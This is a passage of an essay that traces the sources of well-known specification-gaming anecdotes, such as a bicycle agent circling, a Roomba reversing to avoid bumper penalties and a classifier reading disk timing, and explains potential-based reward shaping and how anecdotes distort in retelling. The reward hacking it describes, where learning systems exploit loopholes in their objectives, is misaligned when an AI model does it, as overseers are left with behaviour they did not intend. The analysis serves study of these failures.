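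Accounts that say the bicycle circled "around the goal" could be right, because the phrase could mean a loop with the goal off to one side of the centre. If the program got a fixed reward for every moment of approach, instead of one for every metre, even a slightly off-centre loop would earn as much as any other. Christian says that the bicycle was heading towards the goal 50% of the time, which is exactly true of every circle except one centred on the goal. But neither a per-moment nor a per-metre reward gives the program any reason to prefer a loop around the goal. A program that has barely learned to stay upright, and is rewarded for circling, would more likely circle near where it started.

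Christian's "as quickly as possible" could mean riding faster or finishing more laps. None of the nine actions was pedalling, so the program couldn't choose to ride faster unless the second task added that action. It could finish more laps by riding smaller circles, but this wouldn't have earned more points per metre. A circle of radius *r* is 2π*r* metres long and earns 2*r* points if the goal is outside it, or one point for every 3.14 metres, whatever its size.

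Riding straight at the goal earns one point for every metre, about three times as much as circling. If the goal is 500 metres away, the circling bicycle has to cover almost 1.6 kilometres to earn as many points as one that rides straight there. Circling is therefore the better policy only if the program gives enough weight to rewards in the distant future. Otherwise it was just the first thing the program found that worked. Christian's explanation, that circling was much easier to learn than riding in a straight line, fits the second possibility, and so does the stable loop mentioned in the row.

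Moving the circle changes how capable the bicycle seems. A bicycle that circles the goal has apparently found its destination but never reaches it, which suggests good steering and an odd sort of cunning, while one that circles near the start has hardly begun to solve the problem.

### A reward that cancels around a loop

Ng and colleagues show how to give extra rewards without creating this kind of loophole. The designer assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state of the task. The program earns points when the potential rises and loses them when it falls. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −500 at 500 metres and 0 at the goal.

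On the last circle in the table, the distance at the farthest point is 510 metres. Over the four quarters of a lap from there, it changes to about 500, then 490, 500 and back to 510. If there is no penalty for moving away, the program gets 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 20 points. With the potential-based reward, it gets 10 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 0.

This works for any loop and any potential. If Φ(*s*) is the potential of state *s*, going from *s*₁ to *s*₂ to *s*₃ and back to *s*₁ earns

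[Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + [Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₃)] = 0.

Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel out. The same cancellation would stop the soccer player from vibrating. If the potential is 1 when the player has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, the player loses a point when it lets go of the ball and only regains that point when it touches the ball again.

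Most reinforcement learning programs also *discount* later rewards, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is slightly less than 1. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ then has to be γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). A single lap no longer adds up to exactly zero, but the terms still cancel from one step to the next. The first step contributes γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), which removes the γΦ(*s*₁). After *n* steps, all that remains is

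γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀).

For a bicycle that starts 500 metres away and circles forever, the first term shrinks to nothing and the total approaches 500. A bicycle that reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, also gets 500. The extra rewards therefore favour neither, and the reward for arriving, which only the second bicycle collects, decides between them. (As Parr notes, people sometimes skip the discount in the formula. If the program still discounts its rewards, a lap that approaches first and retreats afterwards then earns slightly more than nothing.)

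Christian sums up the result as advice to reward states of the environment rather than the agent's actions. His example is a friend's small daughter, who got praise for sweeping up some rubbish, then tipped it back onto the floor and swept it up again. Her father should have praised the clean floor. This is a good rule of thumb, but rewarding a state can also go wrong. If a designer rewards the bicycle for every second it spends near the goal, and arriving ends the ride, the best policy may be to stay nearby, for instance by circling the goal. Ng and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the *change* in potential.

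Ng and colleagues write that any extra reward that isn't a change in potential "may" lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task. Parr explains that every such reward changes the best policy in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. Andre and Teller's kicking score was a reward of this kind, but they capped it at a hundredth of a point, so it could never outweigh a goal.

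Lu and colleagues state the guarantee for a single agent in a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A soccer match against opponents who are also learning doesn't fit that model. The theorem also covers only the extra rewards, so it can't help when the main objective has a loophole. If the player that forced the throw-in was rewarded only for scoring, there were no extra rewards to fix.

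## The backwards Roomba and the hard-disk timing trick

The throw-in goal reached the master list from a conference talk. Two other entries came from web posts. In one, a neural network controlling a Roomba robot vacuum learned to drive backwards because the robot has bumpers only at the front. In the other, an evolved image classifier labelled images by the position of their files on a hard disk.

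### A tweet in three sentences

The description in the Roomba row of *Specification Gaming Examples* is a quotation from a Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh. Smingleigh had connected a neural network to the robot and wanted it to get around without bumping into things, so Smingleigh set up rewards "to encourage speed and discourage hitting the bumper sensors". The network learned to drive backwards.

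Smingleigh tells this in the first person, as the robot's owner and the one who chose the rewards. If it happened, this is a first-hand account, like most of those in the 2018 collection. But the witnesses in that collection signed their own names, whereas "Custard Smingleigh" looks like a pseudonym, and the row's video column is blank. The three sentences are also structured like a joke, with the missing rear bumpers as the punchline. That is hardly evidence against the story, since plenty of true stories are told this way, but it means a reader can't tell from the wording whether Smingleigh was reporting an experiment or making fun of neural networks.

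The row has no date, but it links to a tweet, and Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's ID number. Dividing that number by 2²² gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. This tweet was posted on 8 November 2018, shortly after midnight in London. The master list was seven months old by then, so the story can't have been among the examples Krakovna started with.

She credits a Tumblr blog called Butterfly in the Well. The link contains the names of two other Tumblr users, which suggests that the blog's owner was reposting something they had already shared. None of them would have seen the robot. As with the falling creatures, a row that lists several names may still have only one witness.

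The tweet also appears on Gwern Branwen's page, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, where a "Roomba 650" "learned" to drive backwards. In the master list, a "Roomba" "learnt" to do so. Both sources present the text as a quotation, so at least one is inexact unless Smingleigh posted the story twice. The spelling doesn't matter, but anyone repeating the experiment would want to know the model.

### Why reversing pays

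The website Explain that Stuff describes a Roomba as having two wheels, each with its own motor. A program that controls both motors can therefore easily drive it backwards. A Roomba can also be connected to outside software. Hokkaido University's *Spotlight on Research #11* (2014) features one in a university laboratory that starts cleaning when somebody sends it a tweet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns a point for every second at full speed and loses ten points whenever a bumper is pressed. Before it has learned to steer, it hits something every ten seconds and spends two of those seconds getting free. Driving forwards, it earns 8 − 10 = −2 points every ten seconds. In reverse, it collides just as often but earns 8 points, because no bumper registers the collisions. To earn as much driving forwards, it would have to cut its collisions to one a minute.

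Reversing is also much easier to learn than steering. According to Explain that Stuff, a Roomba runs for perhaps 90 minutes on a charge. If the program spent half that time going forwards, it would collect 270 penalties, which is plenty to learn not to go forwards but maybe not enough to learn its way around a living room. So the story is roughly what we would expect if a hobbyist trained one robot over a weekend.

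This depends on how Smingleigh measured speed, which the tweet leaves open.

| What counts as speed | Reward for pushing backwards against a wall | What the rewards favour |
|---|---|---|
| The speed the program asks for, in either direction | Full | Reversing, even into a wall for ever |
| The turning of the wheels, in either direction | Full if the wheels slip, none if they stall | Reversing, and leaving the wall if the wheels stall |
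| Movement over the floor, in either direction | None | Reversing and getting away from walls |
| Forward movement only | None | Driving forwards if bumps are rare, otherwise staying put or reversing |

The first three cases are the only ones where reversing gains the robot anything that standing still wouldn't. The third is harder to set up than it looks. Reasonably Polymorphic's *I Built a Terrible Roomba* describes a home-made robot vacuum that couldn't distinguish driving down a long hallway from pushing against a couch, because its motors gave no feedback when they stalled.

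The bumpers are also a proxy for collisions. Smart and Kaelbling (2002), writing about reinforcement learning on real robots, suggest that a robot learning to avoid obstacles might get 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. They remark that rewards often correspond to physical events. Smingleigh's penalty corresponded to a pressed switch, and a robot in reverse could hit an obstacle without pressing it.

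*Problem and Setup* documents a hobby project in which a small driving robot closes the gap by detecting collisions with an accelerometer, which can register a jolt from any side. The robot moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres a second, and the learning program controlled only the steering. The robot backed away after a collision, but this was an automatic recovery move that the program did not control.

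A robot can learn to reverse even without a command for moving backwards. In another row of the master list, a line-following robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on the track. It learned to go backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track around a curve. The row doesn't include the geometry, but this would work if the robot turned by running one wheel backwards while the other stood still. With wheels 12 centimetres apart, a 30-degree turn moves the middle of the robot back about 3 centimetres, and the same turn the other way moves it back another 3 and straightens it out.

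That row cites a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew on teaching with Lego robots, and credits him with passing the story on. He seems to have vouched for it both in the paper and to the list. Anyone who wants a story about a robot that cheated by reversing can use his, since it comes from a named researcher.

Repeating Smingleigh's experiment would be cheap. It would take a Roomba with a controllable interface, a written definition of speed, a ceiling camera to count the real collisions, and a second set of runs with a switch on the back bumper. If the robot drives backwards in the first set but not in the second, the missing sensor explains the behaviour.

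### A comment about Microsoft

The second story comes from a 2013 comment on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The programmer Adam Ierymenko posted it under a link to an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. MacDailyNews' *Ballmer's poisonous employee ranking system helps explain beleaguered Microsoft's decline* (2013) quotes the article, in which Will Oremus, writing for *Slate*, argued that the ranking had inadvertently encouraged people to spend their time on office politics.

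This explains how a story about a hard disk ended up there. People who are rewarded for a number find ways to raise it, and so do evolved programs. Ierymenko was presumably offering an analogy, which doesn't need dates or data in a comment thread.

The one-line row in the master list describes a genetic algorithm that was meant to classify images and evolved a "timing attack", which let it work out the labels from where the files sat on the hard drive. In computer security, a *timing attack* means working out something hidden from how long an operation takes. Branwen's page, which the row credits, has almost the same line followed by a bare link. Neither summary identifies who ran the experiment, so a reader of the lists can't tell whether Ierymenko did it himself, watched it or heard about it from a colleague. That makes the story harder to classify than the Roomba one, whose teller at least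 claims to have been there.

### How a disk could give away a label

People often keep pictures for a classifier in one folder per category and copy the folders to the disk one after another. The cat pictures may then be stored together near the outer edge of the disk and the dog pictures further in. A hard disk spins at a constant rate and holds more data on its longer outer tracks, so it reads data from them faster.

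Take a disk that reads 200 megabytes a second near the edge and 100 near the middle, and spins 7,200 times a minute. One turn takes 8.3 milliseconds, so the start of a file arrives under the reading head after a random wait of up to 8.3 milliseconds. If we ignore the time it takes to move the head, a program that knew only the loading time could do this well on two equally common categories:

| Size of each picture | Reading time near the edge | Reading time near the middle | Best possible accuracy |
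|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 53% |
| 500 kilobytes | 2.5 ms | 5 ms | 65% |
| 1 megabyte | 5 ms | 10 ms | 80% |
| 2 megabytes | 10 ms | 20 ms | 100% |

The accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two reading times, with the gap measured as a percentage of one turn of the disk. If the gap is longer than a turn, the two ranges of loading time don't overlap. An older, slower disk would leave larger gaps for the same pictures.

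The head's movement is also a clue, but a less direct one, because it depends on where the head was before. A long delay mostly shows that the category has changed since the last picture. A program could use that only if it stored its previous answer, much as the networks that ignored the food had to respond to their last reward.

After a computer has read a picture once, it usually keeps a copy in memory, so the next reading takes almost no time wherever the file is on the disk. An evolutionary algorithm tests many candidates on the same pictures, so the timing clue would soon disappear unless the collection was too big to fit in memory. A thousand one-megabyte pictures would fit easily in the memory of an ordinary computer from 2013, but not in that of one from the 1990s. The year in the row is the year of the comment, so the experiment could have been older.

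The more serious obstacle is that most image classifiers receive the pixels only after a picture has loaded, so they have no information about how long loading took. For the story to be true, the candidates must have had a clock or something that served as one. For instance, they may have opened the files themselves and counted steps until the data arrived. This is the first thing to ask Ierymenko about, and his answer would probably settle whether the story is possible as it appears in the lists.

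Disk timing can carry information. In 2026 Slashdot reported on FROST, an attack in which a web page measures how quickly the visitor's solid-state drive responds and infers which other sites and apps are open. But FROST detects other programs competing for the drive, not where a file is stored. A solid-state drive has no spinning disk or moving head, so Ierymenko's clue would be much weaker there or absent. A few months before the Microsoft discussion, Bernstein (2013) wondered whether a computer could "hear audio via drive-access timings" without a microphone. His question shows that programmers were already thinking about what disks might reveal, and one of them could have imagined the classifier as easily as observed it.

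Even if the timing trick was observed, the explanation could be wrong. Pictures stored by category tend to get loaded by category, so a classifier could be using their order instead of the disk's timing. Shuffling the order without moving the files would defeat a classifier that relied on order. Loading every picture into memory beforehand would defeat one that relied on timing, while leaving the order intact. Swapping the locations of the cats and the dogs would be the most convincing test, because a classifier that relied on location should then swap its answers. *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story* (2024), an essay by one of the researchers who re-analysed a related machine-learning attack, has a title that fits the danger that a model picks up a real signal and its builders misidentify it.

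On Branwen's page, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich describes a project in which his students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box at a time, and so one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the parts of the picture it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles. The error had the same cause as the one in the disk story, since somebody had sorted the material by category before the computer got it. In a single paragraph, Dietterich identifies the project as his own and explains how he found the fault, which shows that a short web anecdote can include these details.

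### "Ierymenko, 2013"

Here are the two web stories in the master list, next to Vamplew's.

| | Backwards Roomba | Disk timing | Line-following robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Custard Smingleigh | Ierymenko, 2013 | Vamplew, 2004 |
| Original source | A tweet | A Hacker News comment | A paper |
| Credit | A Tumblr blog | Gwern Branwen | Peter Vamplew |

The author column lists both the disk story and the Lego story by surname and year, which is how researchers cite papers. The column has dozens of such entries, most of them for actual papers. Anyone who copies only the description and the author into a slide or an article will make a forum comment look like a publication.

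The next column prevents the mistake. For the disk story it has "Hacker News comment on", followed by the full title of the article about Microsoft, and for the Roomba it has "Custard Smingleigh's tweet". Whoever filled in these rows was quite open about the sources, and improved on Branwen's page, which gives no author for the disk story. These citations are also more accurate than some of the scholarly ones. The vibrating soccer robot's row cites a paper by people who didn't see the robot, while the Roomba's row cites the person who claims to have owned it.

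So the levelling comes mostly from people describing a whole table by its typical row. In the comments under Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat*, someone answered a wish for "links to the studies" by pointing to the master list as the original "with references to the studies". That describes most of the list fairly, but a reader who accepted it would expect a study behind the disk story, and would have to check that row's source to find out otherwise.

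Some tweets are better evidence than others. University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) is a post by a supervisor about a student who was evolving soft robots in simulation. The student's graph of fitness over the generations looked just as it should for a healthy run, and the supervisor uses it to warn against relying on numbers alone. The post has a date, an institution, a graph, and two people who looked at the result. A column for the kind of evidence would separate it from Smingleigh's tweet, even though both are the same kind of document.

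A writer can flag an unverified story in one sentence. Branwen's page quotes three reinforcement-learning anecdotes from Alex Irpan, who adds that they are "all secondhand accounts" and that he hasn't seen videos, though none of them sounds implausible to him. The disk story appears on the same page without any such caveat. Branwen is generally careful about sources. Most of the page is his attempt to trace the story of a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but detected the weather instead. He concludes that the story probably grew out of a question somebody asked at a talk in the 1960s, and he advises against repeating it even as a useful fiction. By his standard, the two web stories are better sourced than the tank story, because each can be traced to an identifiable teller.

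### A real-world example

The Roomba story later appeared in an online discussion about risks from AI. Someone collecting evidence had noticed that nearly all the examples of specification gaming came from demonstrations and toy environments, and asked for the strongest examples from deployed systems. One person replied with the Roomba row from the master list, without Smingleigh's name, and wondered whether it counted.

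The backwards Roomba counts as a deployed system in one sense, since the robot was a physical object in somebody's home, if the story is true. But a hobbyist had replaced the manufacturer's steering with an experimental version, which makes it a toy environment, even in a real home. A reader who saw "Roomba" under the heading of deployed systems could easily think that the product had failed.

Asking for a real-world example pushes people towards weak evidence. Most of the list takes place in simulators and video games, so someone looking for something real will soon find the vacuum cleaner, and a familiar household machine is more persuasive than a circuit diagram. The list also includes physical cases documented in papers. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one, and the result needed components that weren't connected to the rest. According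 to the summary on Branwen's page, the circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range of room temperature in which it had evolved, and it got worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip. Further evolution repaired it in the new position, but moving it back could then make it worse again. Thompson could only suggest how the unconnected parts might affect the circuit, such as through the power wiring, but he had measured what the circuit did, and readers can look up the measurements.

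## The reappearing key and the game superweapons

In two rows of the master list, the second half of the description undercuts the first. One row is about a key that reappeared in an old Atari game, and the other is about computer-controlled spaceships with impossible guns.

### A key that came back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding enemies. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because a program that moves at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, an OpenAI blog post from July 2018, describes a way around this problem. The researchers, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen, recorded one game of their own, which scored 71,500 points. The program started near the end of the recording and learned to finish from there. Whenever at least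 a fifth of its attempts matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point back a little, until the program was playing the whole game, in which it scored 74,500 points.

The row in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the program learning to "exploit a flaw in the emulator to make a key re-appear". (An *emulator* is software that imitates the original console.) A bracketed note adds that this "may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug" and links to a discussion on Hacker News.

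The claim about the emulator came from the experimenters. It is still in the caption to their video in *atari reset*, OpenAI's public repository for their code. But they had dropped it by December 2018, when they published *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

| | Video caption in the repository, last updated 22 November 2018 | Paper, 8 December 2018 |
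|---|---|---|
| How the program beat the recording | It picked up more diamonds | It picked up more diamonds |
| What it did about the key | "learns to exploit a flaw in the emulator" | "makes use of a feature of the game that was unknown to us" |
| Why the key came back | The program made it reappear | Enough time had passed |

The surrounding sentences are almost the same in both, so the researchers seem to have reused the caption and replaced the part that was wrong. The paper doesn't mention the earlier claim, so readers would have to compare the paper with the repository to learn that the claim was corrected.

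The program also gets less credit in the new wording, because it took advantage of a key that had come back by itself rather than making the key reappear. This happens at 4:25 in a double-speed video, or almost nine minutes into the game. Salimans and Chen had played for about 15 minutes without discovering it, perhaps because they were in a different room when the key returned.

Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key a feature of the game, rather than a bug or a flaw in the emulator, but they don't explain how they found out. Seeing the key reappear on a real Atari console would rule out an emulator flaw, but a bug in the game would show up there too. Finding a timer in the game's code that the programmer had put in on purpose would make a bug unlikely. Even without that explanation, their paper is better evidence than the forum discussion, because it comes from the people who made the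 original claim and had no obvious reason to give up a more exciting story.

In April 2024, the row still had "may be" and still linked to the blog post. The post and the paper have the same title and year, so the row's "Salimans & Chen, 2018" fits either. A writer who copied the claim about the emulator and looked up the reference could cite the paper, which contradicts that claim.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI ever amended the post. In June 2026 its main text had no mention of the key and no correction notice. The claim may have been in a video caption there too, and captions can disappear when a company rebuilds its website. But nobody seems to have revised the post to match the paper. The post still gives the time the method needs to learn a sequence of *N* actions as "linear in *N*". The paper has "quadratic", because the program must learn what to do in each of *N* states and needs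 about *N* steps for each one. For 20 actions, that is roughly 400 steps, compared with about a million for a program that explores at random.

If the key returns by design, this isn't specification gaming. Salimans and Chen wanted a high score, and a human player who knew about the key would have used it too. They don't credit the key with the extra 3,000 points. Krakovna meant to leave out behaviour that was merely surprising, so the row would have to come off the list if the correction were confirmed, but the wording "may be" lets it stay. Anyone who needs an example of an exploit in this game could look into another row, which describes a program called Go-Explore using a bug to stay in a treasure room and collect unlimited points.

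### Railguns that fired like shotguns

Elite Dangerous is a multiplayer spaceship game made by Frontier Developments. The game controls many of the ships. A 2016 update made these ships better at fighting and gave them access to modified weapons. Players then began to meet opponents with guns that shouldn't have existed.

In the row "Superweapons", the game's AI "started crafting overly powerful weapons". The row then quotes an unnamed speaker, who blamed a networking fault that "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". (NPCs, or non-player characters, are the ones the game controls.) According to PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs*, the speaker was Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community. The row cites Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) and credits Stuart Armstrong, who had included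 the story in a list of AIs "behaving badly".

Antonaci's explanation is a weak correction, because in his sentence the AI still does the merging. A reader can easily accept both halves of the row and conclude that the network fault was a loophole that the AI found. Journalists at the time read it in much the same way. PC Gamer's writer pointed out that the ships weren't crafting weapons from recipes, but then described the AI as "building entirely new WMDs". Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* says the AI "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself" immediately before giving Antonaci's statement. Game Developer's *Frontier inadvertently drives Elite* opens with a remark in which he tried to be clearer: "We don't think the AI became sentient in a Skynet-style uprising!" However, the article's full headline still describes the AI as creating superweapons.

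The programmer who introduced the bug and fixed it gave the best account of it in a thread on Frontier's forum, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. He signed himself Mark.

Each weapon in the game has a block of 40 to 50 values that control things like its range and rate of fire. The weapon has a *pointer*, which stores the block's location in memory. To make weapons modifiable, Mark had to change how these pointers worked. Each computer-controlled ship runs on one player's machine, and control passes to another player's machine when the ship moves out of range. A particular sequence of events during this handover could leave a weapon's pointer on a different weapon's values. Those values were valid in themselves, so the game's error checks didn't catch the mistake.

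Mark's example is a railgun with the values of a slugshot, which fires 12 shots at a time. The game calculated the ammunition, power and heat for a slugshot and set the number of shots to 12. Another part of the program still treated the weapon as a railgun, so it fired 12 railgun shots. Often this was only a visual effect, but on some machines the shots did real damage. Mark's favourite was a huge plasma accelerator that fired in every frame of the game "because it thought it was a beam laser".

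He talks about the gun as if it had beliefs, but the AI flying the ship played no part in the bug. The bug never affected players' own weapons because a player's ship is never handed to another machine. No optimizer was scoring the weapons against an objective, choosing between them or learning from the results, so the story isn't specification gaming, and the row doesn't belong in the list.

The bug's results may have looked like the work of an optimizer because of which weapons people noticed. According to Mark, the bug could combine almost any two weapons. In a hypothetical case, a railgun and a slugshot could get each other's damage values.

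| Weapon | Damage per shot | Shots at a time | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary railgun | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary slugshot | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Railgun with slugshot values | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Slugshot with railgun values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same mistake makes one gun twelve times as powerful and the other almost useless. Players would complain about the powerful gun but probably wouldn't notice the useless one. Almost all the complaints would then be about devastating weapons, and it would look as if something had been picking the good combinations.

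Massively OP, a site about multiplayer games, briefly summarized Mark's explanation that the modifications had been fetching the wrong data, and directed readers to a detailed technical breakdown. But a list-maker who worked from Kotaku's article would have seen only the vaguer statement. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms from AI, includes the Kotaku article under the title "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game", so a second collection also presents the AI as the cause.

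### Silent edits and frozen copies

Krakovna could fix both rows in a few minutes. In the key row, she could replace "may be" with a link to the paper. She could delete the superweapons row or replace its first sentence with one about a misdirected pointer.

Hardly anyone would know if an entry were corrected. The list has no column for the date of an entry or the reason for a change, so a reader can't tell whether the note about the key was there from the start or added years later. Someone who used the superweapons story in a talk in 2019 would have no reason to open the spreadsheet again. If Krakovna deleted the row, somebody else could submit the same story through the form. It would be better to keep the row, mark it as withdrawn and explain why.

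The April 2024 copy has the opposite problem, because it will keep the old wording even when Krakovna improves the original. Slides, articles and downloaded spreadsheets also keep old wording, usually without the copy's brief note of where the rows came from.

A dated copy preserves mistakes, but outsiders also need one to detect a silent edit. If someone removes the superweapons row from the live list, anyone can compare the list with *Specification Gaming Examples* and see that the row was there in 2024.

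### New words for the same stories

Lehman and colleagues revised their collection more openly. The preprint server keeps every version, numbered and dated, so readers can compare them line by line. The team changed the heading "Selection gone wild" to "Misspecified fitness functions", replaced "trickery" with "exploits", and added a note that surprise is subjective.

These changes make the paper a little duller but more accurate. "Selection gone wild" suggests a process that has escaped control, whereas a misspecified fitness function is the experimenter's mistake. "Exploits" still sounds deliberate to some readers, but programmers use it for any behaviour that takes advantage of a fault, and unlike "trickery", it doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

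The journal version makes it clearer what kind of mistake each story illustrates, but the revisions improved the evidence much less. The stories of the carbon atoms, the tic-tac-toe program and the hiding robots are no easier to check in the journal than in the preprint.

The master list links to the preprint without a version number, so anyone who clicks the link sees the newest version, with the revised wording. The descriptions in the list's rows don't update automatically, and neither do the blog posts that people wrote about the paper in the spring of 2018, so people who copy text from them may miss the revisions.

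### The tanks that came from a question

Someone with no control over the original can also publish a correction as a separate document. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is the best-known example among these stories.

In the usual version of the legend, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the researchers' photographs and fails on new ones. Somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

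Branwen collected versions published between 1992 and 2017, and they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The sun shines on the tanks in some versions and on the empty forest in others. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, or during a demonstration for the military. In a version told in a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the network controlled robot tanks, which would "start firing like crazy" on hazy days. No version traces back to a report of the experiment.

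The earliest published version that Branwen quotes in full is from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who introduced it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year in nearly the same words, but without "legend", so the caveat was lost even though the story had not passed to a new teller.

The tank story probably began as a question after a talk. In 2013 Edward Fredkin, who had worked on computer vision in the 1960s, wrote to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He said that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks, and had stood up afterwards to suggest that it was only distinguishing a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen thinks that people repeated this as a good point about method, and that at some point they began to describe the possible flaw as a real one. Later tellers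 then had to invent how the researchers had found out.

Branwen suspects the talk was about a project at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and his colleagues tried to recognize tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 study by the team describes a processing step that removes a picture's overall brightness, which would have made Fredkin's explanation unlikely.

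This is a good case, but parts of it are inference. Fredkin didn't identify the speaker, so the link to Kanal is Branwen's guess. Fredkin was also remembering a meeting from half a century earlier, and classified reports could describe a failure that outsiders never heard about. The versions contradict one another, so most must be false in their details. Branwen says the core of the story, that a network once mistook the weather for tanks, "probably never happened", and that seems about right.

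A newer story on the same page shows how fast this can happen even when the source is easy to find. In 2017 a writer described a network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but had learned to look for snow. Branwen traced this to a paper from the year before, in which researchers had trained the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would spot the problem when shown an explanation of its decisions. Almost all of them did. The researchers had stated their purpose plainly, but within about a year the flaw was being described as an accident.

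### Who reads a debunking?

Many people doubted the tank story long before Branwen investigated it, but told it anyway. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". Gordon Rugg called it "probably an urban legend" in a 2007 statistics book and then told it in full. But a computing textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur presented it as a real military project in 2003, and the story was still in the third edition in 2014.

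These retellings don't measure whether Branwen's debunking worked, because most of them were in print before he could have influenced them. They do suggest that doubt alone isn't enough to stop a useful story. A separate debunking has a further disadvantage, since nothing in the textbook would lead a student to Branwen's page. (Even a formal retraction, which journals attach to the paper itself, doesn't stop other researchers from citing it.)

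In the 2024 copy of the master list, ten rows credit Branwen, and nine of them link to his page about the tanks. The links all go to a section near the end, "Alternative Examples", where he collected the bicycle, the timing attack and others as better illustrations of what can go wrong. Readers who follow them land below the history of the legend and his argument against telling stories that aren't true, so they can miss the debunking even though it is on the same page.

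The tank story isn't in the list, which may be a small success for Branwen. It may also be absent simply because it involves badly chosen photographs rather than badly chosen objectives, the list's subject. Branwen makes this distinction himself.

The master list leaves out at least one useful detail from his page. His entry for the vibrating soccer robot attributes it to "David Andre & Astro Teller in Ng et al 1999", presumably because Ng and colleagues credit them in the paper. The row in the master list keeps the anecdote in almost the same words but drops both names, although they appear in the source it credits.

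## What experiments on retelling and citation have measured

The names of Andre and Teller disappeared in a single copying step. The stories can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen, because people mostly investigate the ones that look wrong. Researchers have measured the error rate in other material, usually medical papers, by choosing the texts first and then counting the errors.

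### Summaries of summaries

In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) ran a version of the game of telephone. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid online workers to shorten them. One worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64 characters, or about ten words. Each abstract went through eight chains. For each abstract, workers also wrote eight summaries of each length directly from the original.

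Any ten-word summary leaves a lot out, so the direct summaries were needed for comparison. If a summary at the end of a chain is worse than a direct one of the same length, the retelling caused the difference.

The chains did worse than the direct summaries, especially at preserving the study's conclusion. The share of conclusions that survived in full was more than 15 percentage points lower in the chains according to the paper's results, and about 25 points lower according to its introduction. Details about the participants were preserved better. At 64 characters, they made up 29% of the facts that survived in full in the chains, compared with 14% in the direct summaries. Conclusions made up 4% and 13%, respectively.

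One abstract described a study in which coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but the association reversed once the researchers adjusted for smoking. That reversal was the study's finding. In one chain, someone cut it to save space, and the final summary contradicted the study.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for minor details becoming more prominent as a story is retold. The mushroom row is an extreme case because an example and a joke became the subject of the experiment.

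A good summary in the middle of a chain could help. Workers who started from the best available summary preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as those who started from the abstract, except for the conclusion and the treatment under study. Workers who did well on a medical quiz lost fewer facts when they had the original. Further down a chain, their knowledge made no significant difference to how many facts they lost, because they couldn't restore what somebody else had already cut. Krakovna was in a similar position when she edited summaries from older lists.

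Information may change differently when people pass it on in speech. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people passed on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, in conversation. Pieces of information vanished, changed or appeared at roughly constant rates, whatever they were about. Losses at a constant rate still add up, so if each retelling lost a fifth of the details (an invented figure), 64% would remain after two retellings and 33% after five.

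The workers in the written experiment saw only the previous summary, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A row in the master list links to a source, so a reader can check it and correct errors introduced in retelling. The list's compilers could also copy text, which seems to help. In the later steps of the chains, summaries that kept more of the original key phrases lost less of the meaning. By that measure, quoting Smingleigh's tweet was better than paraphrasing it.

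### References that don't support the claim

A link helps only if it leads to the right document. In medicine, many studies have compared the references in published articles with the claims they are meant to support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 "quotations", or claims with a reference attached. It estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. The rate hadn't improved since the 1980s, and it varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

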